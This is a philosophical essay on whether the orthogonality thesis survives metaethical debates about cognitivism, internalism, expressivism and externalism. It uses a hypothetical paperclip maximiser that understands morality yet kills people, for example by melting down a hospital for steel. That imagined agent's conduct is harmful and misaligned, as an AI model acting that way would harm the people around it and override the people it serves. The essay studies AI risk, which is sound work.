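# The orthogonality thesis and the metaethical puzzle of cognitivism, internalism and Humean motivation

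## The three-way puzzle and the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a mind could possibly combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, which is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It matters to the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence because, if it is true, nobody can infer that a machine will be decent from the fact that it is very clever. The stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined, very capable agent whose only final goal is for there to be as many paperclips as possible.

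Whether a highly intelligent agent could go on caring only about paperclips depends partly on what a moral judgment is. If moral judgments are beliefs, a good enough reasoner would come to hold the true ones, much as it would in physics or arithmetic. If, in addition, nobody can judge an act wrong without feeling some pull against doing it, then a paperclip maximiser that became intelligent enough would have a motive to stop. But an old and still popular doctrine, usually credited to David Hume, holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Each of the three ideas is attractive, but together they appear inconsistent. Michael Smith, a moral philosopher at Princeton, built his book *The Moral Problem* (1994) around this conflict.

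### Three claims and a contradiction

Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, repeats the three claims as they stood in the book. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Cognitivism: a moral judgment such as "it is right that I do this" expresses a belief about an objective matter of fact.
2. Motivational internalism: someone who judges it right to do a thing has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it.
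3. The Humean theory of motivation: an agent has a motivation to act just in case she has a suitable desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, where the belief and the desire are, in Hume's phrase, "distinct existences".

Cognitivism fits the way people argue about moral questions, as if there were something to get right. Smith supports internalism with an example, which Faraci and McPherson (2016) take as their starting point in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation*. Smith and a friend are at home on a Sunday afternoon while a charity collects door to door for famine relief. Smith is unsure whether to give, they talk it over, and the friend convinces him that he should. When the collector knocks, we expect Smith to give. If he doesn't, we look for a special explanation, such as that he has since changed his mind or is weak-willed. Faraci and McPherson point out that this expectation is unusual.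 Nobody would be puzzled if Smith gave nothing after merely coming to believe that his money would help the charity's mission, or that etiquette calls for a donation.

The same example brings out the contradiction.

1. Smith judges that he ought to give to famine relief. By cognitivism, this judgment is a belief.
2. By internalism, it is necessary that while he makes this judgment he has some motivation to give (leaving "other things being equal" aside for a moment).
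3. By the Humean theory, he has that motivation only if he has a suitable desire, for instance a desire that the hungry eat.
4. So it is necessary that if he has the belief, he has the desire.
5. But the Humean theory also makes the belief and the desire distinct existences, and of two distinct things either could exist without the other. So he could have the belief and lack the desire.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other.

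The puzzle depends on the words "necessary" and "distinct". If internalism were only the claim that people who judge they ought to give usually feel some inclination to give, a Humean could accept it and explain the inclination by a common desire to do what one ought. Faraci and McPherson consider a cognitivist who goes further, supposing that everyone who makes such judgments has this desire. They ask why that would be necessarily true, and many philosophers have taken the lack of a good answer as a reason to give up cognitivism.

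Restoring the phrase "other things being equal" complicates the derivation. Daniel Star's encyclopedia entry *Smith, Michael* explains that without the phrase, internalism would rule out people who judge an act right but, through some failure of practical reason, have no motivation to do it, and such people plainly exist. Smith therefore spells internalism out as the claim that anyone who judges an act right either has a motivation to do it or is practically irrational, a view known as conditional internalism. David Brink objected that this weakened claim no longer conflicts with the other two, since someone with the belief but not the desire might simply be irrational. Smith disagreed. Brink seems to have a point on the bare logic, but the puzzle then returns in another form, because someone has to explain how merely lacking a desire could be irrational, and on Hume's view of reason it could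 not be.

Smith values the puzzle mainly as a way to sort metaethical theories. A. J. Ayer kept internalism and the Humean theory, and so denied that moral judgments are beliefs. Philippa Foot kept cognitivism and the Humean theory but gave up internalism, which makes her an externalist. John McDowell kept cognitivism and internalism but gave up the Humean theory. Smith himself thinks the three claims only appear inconsistent. He accepts them all, and his account ties moral belief to what fully rational agents would desire.

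### Why beliefs alone might not motivate

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He holds that reasoning traces either relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or causes and effects in the world, and that neither kind produces action by itself. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. Learning that one thing causes another cannot concern a person who is indifferent to both. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it. Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that. He adds a separate argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* calls the Representation Argument. A passion is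 not a copy of anything, so it cannot be false, and so reason cannot contradict it. In this context he says that he would not be going against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. Later in the *Treatise* he applies his result to morality, arguing that because morals influence what people do and reason alone cannot, the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason.

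Hume's argument is about reasoning, whereas the modern theory is about states of mind. In Hume's own psychology, the belief that a pain is coming produces an aversion to it, but most present-day Humeans don't talk this way. Their usual defence starts from an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket has none, the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping and should fetch some, while the detective has made a mistake in his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are supposed to fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's list because the world is supposed to fit them. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Humeans then argue that having a motive means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world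 has to fit, which is a desire and not a belief.

Smith tried to replace the metaphor with an exact definition. A belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-*p*, whereas a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and disposes her to bring *p* about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, argue that this account fails on either reading of "perception". If perceiving that not-*p* includes believing it, the definition uses the notion of belief to explain belief. If a perception is a mere appearance, the test gives wrong results. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry, so her belief fails the test. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win but loses the desire as soon as the team starts losing, so by Smith's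 test she never wanted it. These objections undermine a popular argument for the Humean theory but do not refute the theory itself, because a Humean may hold that beliefs and desires are distinct without being able to define either.

Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger Humean theory than Smith's. It holds that action requires a desire, and requires no mental state besides a desire and a means-end belief. It also holds that reasoning can change what someone desires only if a desire is already among the premises. Smith's wording has no counterpart to this second claim, and he thinks that a person's beliefs about what she would want if she were more rational can properly shape what she wants now. The difference is large for the paperclip maximiser. Smith's version does not rule out that an agent with no concern for people could come to believe that it ought to spare them and reason from that belief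 to a new desire. Sinhababu's version does rule this out, unless the agent already had some desire for the reasoning to work on.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom claims that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He deliberately avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers take it to require more than these skills. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes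 no side, because his thesis concerns only skills such as planning, and the man could still excel at those.

The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have the memory for a very complicated goal. Having any goal at all may require integrating it with how the agent makes decisions, which could also take some intelligence. A mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong says that the thesis, taken literally, is false. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement (a true sentence that a given formal system cannot prove) for the being it would become if it were more intelligent. He therefore defends the narrower thesis that high-intelligence agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided that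 the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. A goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down would be too complex. For agents that people might actually build, he argues only for the still weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals very little. None of these exceptions concerns morality or applies to the goal of making paperclips.

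Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that some possible agent pursues the goal of making paperclips, since that goal is tractable. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of anything about itself, so pursuing the goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Arbital supports this with a story about aliens who offer enormous wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make paperclips for the aliens, and they would still remember to eat and do useful research. On the strong form, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well.

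The people the aliens pay for paperclips, though, want the paperclips only for the money, and their other values are intact. The story makes it very plausible that *planning* for paperclips is easy. It leaves open whether a mind could keep paperclips as its final goal while understanding everything about that goal, including any moral facts. Arbital concedes that the strong form would be false if a paperclip maximiser needed defective self-reflection to avoid noticing that its goal was pointless. Armstrong's defence has a similar gap. He says that anyone who denies the thesis must accept, for instance, that there is some goal a rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve, which he finds contrary to everything known about human nature. But a society may pursue a goal because someone has threatened it, and those who think that moral insight changes an agent's final goals can accept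 that people under threat can be very effective.

All these versions are claims about what can exist. Arbital claims that there is at least one possible agent with the goal in question, and allows that some particular designs could not be given certain goals. Nothing follows about how common paperclip maximisers would be among the systems that people build, and Bostrom adds that it need not be easy to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal, even for someone who knew how to build the rest of it. To refute a claim that something is possible, one has to show that it is impossible. Evidence that cleverer people are on average kinder, or that most ways of training a machine produce a mild one, would matter for forecasting how machines behave but would not refute the thesis. A necessary connection between high intelligence and the absence of certain goals would refute it. Motivational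 internalism is a serious threat because its defenders offer it as a necessary truth about moral judgment, which would hold for artificial minds as well as human ones.

The thesis might also fail for reasons unrelated to moral insight. According to Arbital, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to the idea that only some goals can stay stable in powerful agents that reflect on themselves, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. In that case orthogonality would be false, but this would not rule out a paperclip maximiser.

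### The intelligence-to-morality argument

Bostrom mentions the objection that concerns him in a single sentence: enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs with it, and those beliefs might necessarily produce certain motivations. Armstrong reports that the view that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally is surprisingly common. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

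1. There are moral truths.
2. Enough intelligence guarantees that an agent grasps them.
3. Grasping them guarantees that the agent has a motivation to act on them.
4. That motivation overrides any contrary final goal.

The conclusion is that a sufficiently intelligent agent must come to have moral goals, and so could not be a paperclip maximiser.

The first two steps rely on cognitivism, because unless moral judgments are beliefs, there is nothing moral for intelligence to discover. The step from grasping moral truths to being motivated by them is related to internalism, and the Humean theory is the standard reason for rejecting that step. So anyone who makes the argument accepts cognitivism and some form of internalism, and must explain what becomes of the Humean theory. The match with internalism is inexact, because internalism ties motivation to moral *judgment*, whether true or false,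 and has no bearing on an agent that makes no moral judgments. Internalism therefore does not support the second step, which is already contentious on Bostrom's definition of intelligence, since someone would have to show that skill at prediction and planning brings moral knowledge.

Internalism does not supply the last step either, because the motivation it guarantees may be weak. In an earlier statement of the puzzle, his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989, with David Lewis and Mark Johnston), Smith says that the reason that comes with a moral judgment need not be overriding. A paperclip maximiser might therefore grasp the moral truths and feel a slight pull towards sparing human beings, but its desire for paperclips could easily outweigh that pull. Strictly speaking, it would no longer be a paperclip maximiser, because paperclips would no longer be the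 only thing it cared about for its own sake. Complete indifference to morality would then be impossible at that level of intelligence, which would be a real limit on the orthogonality thesis. But the agent would still act almost exactly as it did before, so the argument offers no reassurance to the people it threatens without the fourth step.

For each way out of Smith's puzzle, the question is therefore which of these steps it denies or, if it denies none, whether it supports them all. A theory might also reach the same conclusion by another route. Armstrong cites Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978), which argues that every agent, simply by being an agent, must respect the freedom and well-being of others. This kind of argument starts from what acting involves and does not need discoverable moral truths that hold regardless of what anyone wants.

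Three relations between the orthogonality thesis and a metaethical view are easy to confuse. The thesis presupposes a view if it cannot be true unless the view is true. It is compatible with a view if both could be true. It entails that a view is false if they could not both be true. A view can also support the thesis by answering an objection to it, even if the thesis does not presuppose the view. Bostrom claims this about the Humean theory of motivation. Presupposition is by far the hardest of the three relations to establish, because a single coherent non-Humean theory that allows for a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser would show that the thesis does not presuppose the Humean one.

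Arbital identifies one view that the orthogonality thesis rules out, universalist moral internalism, which holds that what is right must, by definition, motivate any entity that understands it. This view is false if a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser could understand what is right and remain unmoved. Later, the same page claims that orthogonality contradicts moral internalism in general, which is too strong. Ordinary motivational internalism concerns those who make moral judgments, so a paperclip maximiser that never makes one is not a counterexample to it.

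## Expressivism, on which moral judgments are not beliefs

Expressivists resolve Smith's puzzle by denying its first claim, cognitivism, which makes their view a form of non-cognitivism. They hold that a person who calls killing wrong expresses an attitude towards killing, and that this attitude is closer to a desire than to a belief. The derivation of the contradiction then fails at its first line, because Smith's judgment that he ought to give to famine relief is not a belief. The judgment is itself the kind of state that moves people, so expressivists don't need to identify a further desire that always accompanies it. Faraci and McPherson suggest that, for anyone who accepts the Humean theory, this is arguably the simplest explanation of why moral judgments always motivate.

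Some evidence from psychology also supports expressivism. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, whose case Faraci and McPherson report, cites findings that people have strong emotions when they think about moral questions, that inducing an emotion can change their moral verdicts, and that people with emotional deficits judge differently. He concludes that moral judgments consist of emotional attitudes. But we would expect much the same findings if emotions merely caused people's moral beliefs, and findings about humans can't by themselves establish what a moral judgment would be in a machine.

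### What "killing is wrong" expresses

A. J. Ayer and C. L. Stevenson defended a form of expressivism known as emotivism. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), Ayer argued that someone who tells a thief that he acted wrongly in stealing money states only that he stole it. The word "wrongly" adds no information, any more than a tone of horror would. On his view, "killing is wrong" expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. Stevenson agreed that moral words express attitudes, and added that speakers use them to influence the attitudes of others. In *Ethics and Language* (1944), his first approximation to the meaning of "this is wrong" was "I disapprove of this; do so as well".

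Stevenson also explained how people can disagree about morality without disagreeing about any fact. Two friends planning to dine together may agree on every fact about a restaurant, including that it has live music, and still disagree about going there because only one of them wants music. He called this disagreement in attitude.

Simon Blackburn, writing from the 1970s onwards, thought that a moral judgment such as "killing is wrong" expresses settled disapproval rather than a passing feeling, along with attitudes towards other people. Someone who thinks killing wrong is typically also hostile to those who kill and to those who tolerate killing, whereas many people dislike a food without minding that others eat it.

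In *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Allan Gibbard (2007) proposes as a first approximation that thinking one ought to do something amounts to planning to do it. Moral judgments in the narrow sense concern feelings. To think an act wrong is roughly to think that it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others. Nobody chooses what to feel, so these judgments are not literally plans, but Gibbard argues that they work in much the same way. If you take some cake that I was hoping for, I may briefly resent you, then reflect that you had as much right to it as I had, and the resentment may subside. My judgment that resentment was unwarranted has acted like a plan not to resent you. On this account, "killing is wrong" expresses something like a plan to feel guilty for killing and to resent others who kill.

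### A machine that lacks the attitude

A paperclip maximiser could know every non-moral fact about a killing, including how much the victim would suffer and who would grieve. It could also predict almost perfectly which acts English speakers will call "wrong". On the accounts of Ayer, Stevenson and Blackburn, none of this knowledge amounts to disapproval. The machine might use the word "wrong" in inverted commas, to report what other people condemn, but it would make no moral judgment of its own. Motivational internalism therefore does not apply to it.

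The machine has also made no mistake of fact or logic. Gibbard takes this point from G. E. Moore, who argued that two people could agree on all the facts of empirical science and still disagree about, say, whether pleasure is the only thing worth wanting for its own sake. The one who is wrong may know the empirical facts, understand the concepts and reason well.

For an emotivist, the intelligence-to-morality argument fails at its first step, because there are no moral truths for the machine to grasp. The third step holds in a modified form, since anyone who did judge killing wrong would have some motivation against it. But an agent can be very intelligent and never make that judgment. This answers the objection to the orthogonality thesis but does not quite prove the thesis. If some factual knowledge necessarily brought an attitude with it, as it would if nobody could fully understand pain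 without being averse to it in others, then enough intelligence might still produce disapproval of killing. The claim that moral judgments are attitudes does not rule this out by itself, so expressivists usually rely on the Humean theory to do so.

Expressivism is easy to confuse with subjectivism, on which moral words describe the speaker's own goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, comes close to subjectivism in a reply to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They had asked why a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go would not come to think, for example, that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that for this machine "negative utility" means winning fewer games, so the thought is false, other things being equal. On that reading, the machine and its critics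 don't disagree, because each side correctly reports a different goal. Expressivists can say that the two sides do disagree, as Stevenson's diners do. They don't define "wrong" as "contrary to my goals" or as any other natural property, and Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, explicitly declines to give such definitions.

### Disagreement in plan

Gibbard's version complicates the claim that the machine makes no moral judgments. The paperclip maximiser may feel no guilt, but it has plans. Suppose it can melt down a hospital for its steel and prefers doing so to every alternative. On Gibbard's account, it then thinks that it ought to melt down the hospital. This is a sincere normative judgment, and it explains why the machine goes on to do it.

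Someone who objects to the machine's plan can make her own plan for the machine's situation, because in Gibbard's scheme plans cover circumstances that the planner will never face. One of his examples is what to prefer if one were Brutus on the Ides of March. She can plan to leave the hospital alone if she were the machine, with all its powers, standing in front of it. The machine plans to melt the building down in the same situation. No one could carry out both plans, so she and the machine disagree about what to do, even if they agree on every fact.

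Whether they also disagree about right and wrong in the narrow sense depends on what the machine plans to feel. An agent with no place for guilt or resentment in its thinking has no view on what warrants them. The machine could plan what to feel if it were human, such as resentment toward anyone who wastes steel, but it would presumably adopt that plan because the resentment leads to more paperclips. Thinking a feeling useful is different from thinking it warranted. A person might find it useful to admire a tyrant who deserves no admiration. The machine therefore seems to have views about what to do but none about what is morally wrong.

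Gibbard's account gives the machine no reason to revise its plans as long as they are coherent. He says that his metaethics "leaves room for any coherent answer whatever" to questions of right and wrong. Coherence can be a demanding standard, as an example he takes from Richard Zeckhauser shows. You must play Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, but you may pay to remove it. Now suppose instead that there are four bullets and that you may pay to remove just one of them. Most people would pay less in the second case. The standard theory of rational choice implies that they should pay more:

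1. Playing with four bullets gives the same chance of survival, one in three, as first playing with three bullets and then, after surviving, playing with two.
2. Removing one bullet of the four raises the chance to one in two. Removing both bullets from the second stage of the other game does the same.
3. So removing one bullet of four is worth as much as removing both of two, which is surely worth more than removing a single bullet.

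Critics reject some of the assumptions behind this theory. Gibbard accepts them but admits that the dispute is open. If the assumptions are right, an agent with coherent policies acts as if it were maximising the expected value of outcomes on some scale, which could be the number of paperclips. The paperclip maximiser would then be coherent, and ordinary people would have more to correct in their plans than it would.

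A paperclip maximiser cannot give a deeper reason for its preference for paperclips, but Gibbard thinks that all planning eventually rests on considerations for which the planner has no further reason. A person may treat the fact that an action would make her suffer as a reason against it, without any further reason for doing so, and Gibbard calls this an intuition. The maximiser treats the fact that an action would produce extra paperclips as a reason for it in the same way.

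People need not defer to the machine just because it is a well-informed planner. Gibbard allows that a person can reason from what she would judge in ideal conditions, such as full information and a calm mind, to what she ought to do. But to call conditions ideal is to plan to trust the judgments made in them, and the machine's intelligence does not oblige anyone to plan to trust a mind that weighs only paperclips.

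### Quasi-realism and the truth the machine misses

Ayer's conclusion that moral statements are neither true nor false is hard to accept, since people often say that it is true that cruelty is wrong, or that they know it is. Blackburn's response, which he calls quasi-realism, starts from attitudes and tries to justify talking as moral realists do. He relies on a minimalist view of truth, on which "it is true that killing is wrong" means no more than "killing is wrong", so anyone who disapproves of killing may assert both sentences. Häggström cites a 2018 interview in which Blackburn complains that some self-described realists add little but table-thumping when they say "it is true that", and says he is just as certain as they are that stomping babies is wrong.

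Blackburn also interprets the claim that morality is independent of opinion as a moral judgment. On his reading, "killing would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" expresses disapproval of killing in all circumstances, including those in which everyone approves of it, although it sounds like a theory about where moral facts come from.

The same treatment extends to the word "belief". If it is true that killing is wrong, people may surely say that they believe it. But then the expressivist accepts the sentence "moral judgments are beliefs", and Smith's puzzle may return. To avoid this, she has to distinguish two senses of "belief". In a thin sense, to believe that killing is wrong is just to be ready to assert it sincerely, and some beliefs in this sense do motivate by themselves. The Humean theory concerns beliefs in a thicker sense, states that are supposed to fit the world, and she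 denies that moral judgments are beliefs in that sense.

James Dreier pointed out in 2004 that the expressivist may not be able to keep the thick sense. Minimalists can also give thin readings of "fact", "represents" and "fits the world", until expressivists and realists accept all the same sentences, a problem he called creeping minimalism. As Golub summarises it in *Metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, Dreier's solution is to look at what each side uses to *explain* moral belief. To explain what it is to believe that killing is wrong, realists appeal to moral facts and properties, whereas expressivists appeal to desire-like attitudes. Simpson (2017) thinks this solution is almost correct.

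A quasi-realist who speaks of moral truth may seem to reopen the intelligence-to-morality argument, because she accepts its first step, that there are moral truths. She can add that killing people for their atoms is wrong and that the paperclip maximiser does not know this. It sounds contradictory for a superintelligence to miss a truth, so perhaps with enough intelligence the maximiser would come to know this one.

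Dreier's distinction helps show why this does not follow. For the quasi-realist, to grasp that killing is wrong is to disapprove of killing, or to have the corresponding plan. The second step of the argument therefore amounts to the claim that enough skill at prediction and planning guarantees disapproval of killing, and adding the words "it is true that" does not support that claim. The machine misses the truth because it lacks an attitude, not because it has failed to detect something.

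Gibbard's remarks on arithmetic strengthen the point. An agent that got numbers wrong would also miscount the pebbles in a basket, so arithmetical mistakes make its predictions worse. He finds no comparable link between moral mistakes and prediction. A paperclip maximiser that misses every moral truth can still count, forecast and plan just as well. A quasi-realist may call it obtuse, but she is then using "intelligence" in a broader sense than Bostrom does.

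### The Frege-Geach problem

The best-known objection to expressivism concerns logic. Peter Geach published it in 1965, drawing on Gottlob Frege. Consider this inference:

1. Killing is wrong.
2. If killing is wrong, then building a machine to kill is wrong.
3. So building a machine to kill is wrong.

The inference is plainly valid. Someone who asserts the first line expresses disapproval of killing. Someone who asserts the second line may have no objection to killing, since she says only what follows *if* it is wrong, so the words "killing is wrong" express no disapproval there. If the meaning of those words consists in the attitude they express, they seem to mean different things in the two lines, and the inference should fail, like any argument in which a word changes meaning partway through.

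Gibbard's reply, the most developed one, explains validity through the combinations of attitudes that a judgment rules out. It relies on an idealised state of mind called a hyperstate, which Morton describes in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment* as including a belief on every question of fact and a plan for every contingency. The first premise rules out every hyperstate without a plan to feel guilt and resentment over killing. The second rules out every hyperstate that has this plan but lacks a plan to feel guilt and resentment over building a machine to kill. All the remaining hyperstates contain the second plan, so anyone who accepts the premises is committed to the conclusion. "Killing is wrong" makes the same contribution to both premises because it picks out the same set of hyperstates in each.

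This reply depends on an account of when plans conflict, which critics have focused on. A person may have no plan against killing because she thinks it permissible, or because she hasn't made up her mind. Nicholas Unwin argued in 1999 that expressivists struggle to tell these states apart. Gibbard says that to think an act permissible is to rule out preferring any alternative, and an undecided person rules nothing out. But he still has to explain why ruling out a preference clashes with having it. Contradictory beliefs clash because they can't both be true. Gibbard's first suggestion is that incoherent plans can't all be carried out, which works for someone who plans to be in California and on Mount Kenya on the same day. It works less well for plans for what to do if one were Brutus, which nobody will carry out. About these he says only that no complete plan for living could include them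 all, which comes close to restating the clash. Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, nonetheless judges that Gibbard and Blackburn have dealt with the problem, and finds objections about the objectivity of moral judgments more pressing.

If the reply fails and expressivism with it, nobody can say that the paperclip maximiser makes no moral judgments simply because it lacks certain attitudes. If moral judgments are beliefs, a machine with every motive to form accurate beliefs might form moral ones too. But Geach's argument concerns the meaning of moral sentences. It does not show that any of them are true, that skill at planning leads to the true ones, or that a machine that believed them would act on them. A defender of the intelligence-to-morality argument would still have to show all of this and also deal with the Humean theory.

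### Hare's argument from universalisability

R. M. Hare also denied that moral judgments are beliefs about moral facts, but he argued that anyone who makes them while thinking clearly must become a utilitarian. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes two features of moral judgments on which he built his theory. They are prescriptive, meaning that they entail imperatives, so sincerely accepting "I ought to do this" involves an overriding desire to do it. They are also universalisable, meaning that anyone who makes a moral judgment must make the same one about every situation with the same general features, whoever occupies each role. For Hare, "killing is wrong" expresses a prescription to everyone not to kill.

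Hare illustrated the effect with a chain of debts. One man owes money to a second, who owes money to a third, and the law allows creditors to send debtors to prison. The second man can simply decide to imprison the first. If he says that he *ought* to, however, he commits himself to the principle that creditors should imprison their debtors, and so to his own imprisonment. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare admitted that a "fanatic" could accept even this, if he cared enough about punishing debtors. *Moral Thinking* (1981) closes the gap with a stronger argument:

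1. To judge that I ought to do something is to prescribe it for every situation of the same kind, whichever position in it I occupy.
2. To suppose myself in another person's position, fully representing what it is like, is to give that person's preferences the weight I would give them if they were mine.
3. So I must give equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them.
4. So I can accept only principles that best satisfy everyone's preferences taken together.

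Hare's view is harder to reconcile with the orthogonality thesis than Ayer's or Gibbard's. His argument relies on a grasp of the logic of "ought" and knowledge of what others want, which a superintelligence would have in abundance, rather than on moral facts for a machine to discover. If a paperclip maximiser reasoned this way, its wish for paperclips would count as one preference among billions, most of them opposed to it.

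Even then, the result would not be entirely safe for humans. Hare weighs preferences by their strength and by how many individuals have them. The strength of a machine's preference is hard to compare with the strength of a human's, especially if the machine feels nothing. A machine that could copy itself might also increase the number of individuals who share its preferences.

The second step is also open to doubt. Hare defended it as part of the meaning of "I", so that anyone who supposes that he is Napoleon already endorses, to some degree, Napoleon's wish to win at Waterloo. The encyclopedia entry asks how logic could dictate a person's attitude to a merely possible situation. A paperclip maximiser can represent exactly how much a person wants to live and still prefer that, if it were that person, someone should turn it into paperclips. It already prefers that its own parts be turned into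 paperclips. By Hare's 1963 standards it would be a consistent fanatic. Munzer (1984), in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, reports that by 1981 Hare thought a fanatic who thinks clearly and still rejects utilitarianism was impossible even in theory. Munzer suspects that Hare's utilitarianism rests on a substantive moral intuition, although Hare claimed to use only logic, facts and the meanings of words.

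The machine can also avoid the argument, because Hare allows an agent to make no moral judgments at all. Hare calls this position universal amoralism, and Munzer notes that his theory cannot rule it out. The paperclip maximiser can say "I will melt down the hospital" without ever saying "I ought to". It then prescribes nothing for other situations, so it has nothing to universalise. Hare accepted this possibility because he wanted human choice to remain free and no "ought" to follow from an "is". He replied to those tempted by amoralism that bringing people up with moral principles generally serves a person's own interests. That reason applies to creatures who depend on one another's goodwill. The maximiser's only interest is in making paperclips, and it might have no such reason if it were powerful enough to do without human cooperation.

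Hare's theory therefore restricts the final goals only of agents that make moral judgments, and leaves the orthogonality thesis intact for the rest. On Gibbard's theory, an agent with plans cannot avoid making judgments about what it ought to do, but those judgments can have any coherent content. An expressivist could threaten the thesis by combining Gibbard's claim that planning involves judging what one ought to do with Hare's claim that every such judgment must give equal weight to everyone's preferences. A paperclip maximiser could not then escape Hare's requirement by declining to make moral judgments. Neither philosopher held both claims, and Hare's would need a better defence than he gave it.

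## Externalism, on which an agent can know what is right and not care

Externalists resolve Smith's puzzle by denying its second claim, motivational internalism. They can still agree that moral judgments are beliefs and that beliefs alone never motivate, because these two claims don't produce a contradiction without internalism. On this view, if Smith judges that he ought to give to famine relief and then gives, his belief and a separate desire together explain the gift. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum reports that those who take moral properties to be natural properties usually identify this desire as a desire to act morally. Externalists hold that someone could have the belief, lack the desire and keep his money.

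According to *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, a 2012 survey by Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, externalism is the most common way for cognitivists to answer the puzzle. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 poll of professional philosophers in which 45% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards externalism and 41% internalism.

An externalist can accept the first two steps of the intelligence-to-morality argument but rejects the third, from grasping moral truths to having a motive to act on them. David Brink, for example, is both a moral realist and an externalist, so he can hold that melting down a hospital for paperclips is really wrong, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would know this, and that the machine might do it anyway. Externalism thus removes one obstacle to the orthogonality thesis but does not prove it.

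### The amoralist and the burden of proof

The usual argument for externalism appeals to the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments and is utterly indifferent to them. Brink's version, from the 1980s, runs roughly as follows:

1. Internalism implies that nobody could possibly make a moral judgment and have no motive to act on it.
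2. We can coherently imagine someone who regards certain demands as moral demands, and not merely as what society calls moral, and who does not care about them.
3. If we can coherently imagine such a person, such a person is possible.
4. So internalism is false.

Real people are awkward examples of agents who know what is right and don't care. *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism* (Bromwich 2013) mentions a bully who readily accepts that he shouldn't taunt a classmate, and a mother with postpartum depression who believes it wrong to neglect her baby but cannot keep to regular feedings. An internalist can reply that both have some motivation, which is all simple internalism requires, though it may be too weak for them to notice.

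Sigrún Svavarsdóttir tried to break the deadlock in 1999 with an argument about method. In her example, Virginia has risked her social position to help a politically persecuted stranger, and she urges Patrick to help another at no apparent risk to himself. Patrick agrees that he is morally obligated to help but says he doesn't care about such matters, and he never shows any regret. An externalist may conclude that Patrick means what he says and has no desire to be moral. An internalist has to say either that Patrick isn't sincerely judging that he ought to help or that something else outweighs his motivation. Externalists can consider all of these explanations, whereas internalists must rule out the externalist's in advance, whatever Patrick does. Svavarsdóttir argued that in an empirical inquiry, anyone who rules out a reasonable rival explanation must justify doing so.

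Bromwich replies that another example puts the burden on externalists. Patrick's twin, Patricia, agrees that she ought to help and then does. Internalists can say either that her judgment necessarily motivated her or that a separate desire did, but externalists have to rule out the first explanation. The parallel with Patrick seems imperfect, because externalism as such allows that Patricia's judgment motivated her. It denies only that the judgment had to motivate her, and nothing she does could show that it had to.

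*Svavarsdóttir's Burden*, a 2012 reply, makes the more promising objection that her argument runs together the conceptual and empirical parts of each explanation. An internalist could presumably accept anything an externalist might discover about Patrick's mind, including that he has a settled belief that helping is obligatory and no motivation at all to help. The internalist would only deny that this belief is a moral judgment, and would need no more evidence for that than for denying that a married man is a bachelor. This defends internalism well, but if internalism is compatible with every discovery about Patrick, it cannot limit what he might do.

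### A paperclip maximiser that writes ethics papers

Suppose the paperclip maximiser needs money for steel and earns it by writing moral philosophy. Its papers on the duty to rescue are the best in the field, and people who follow its advice are grateful for it. When writing stops being the most efficient way to get steel, the machine melts down a hospital, even though this is wrong by the argument of one of its own papers.

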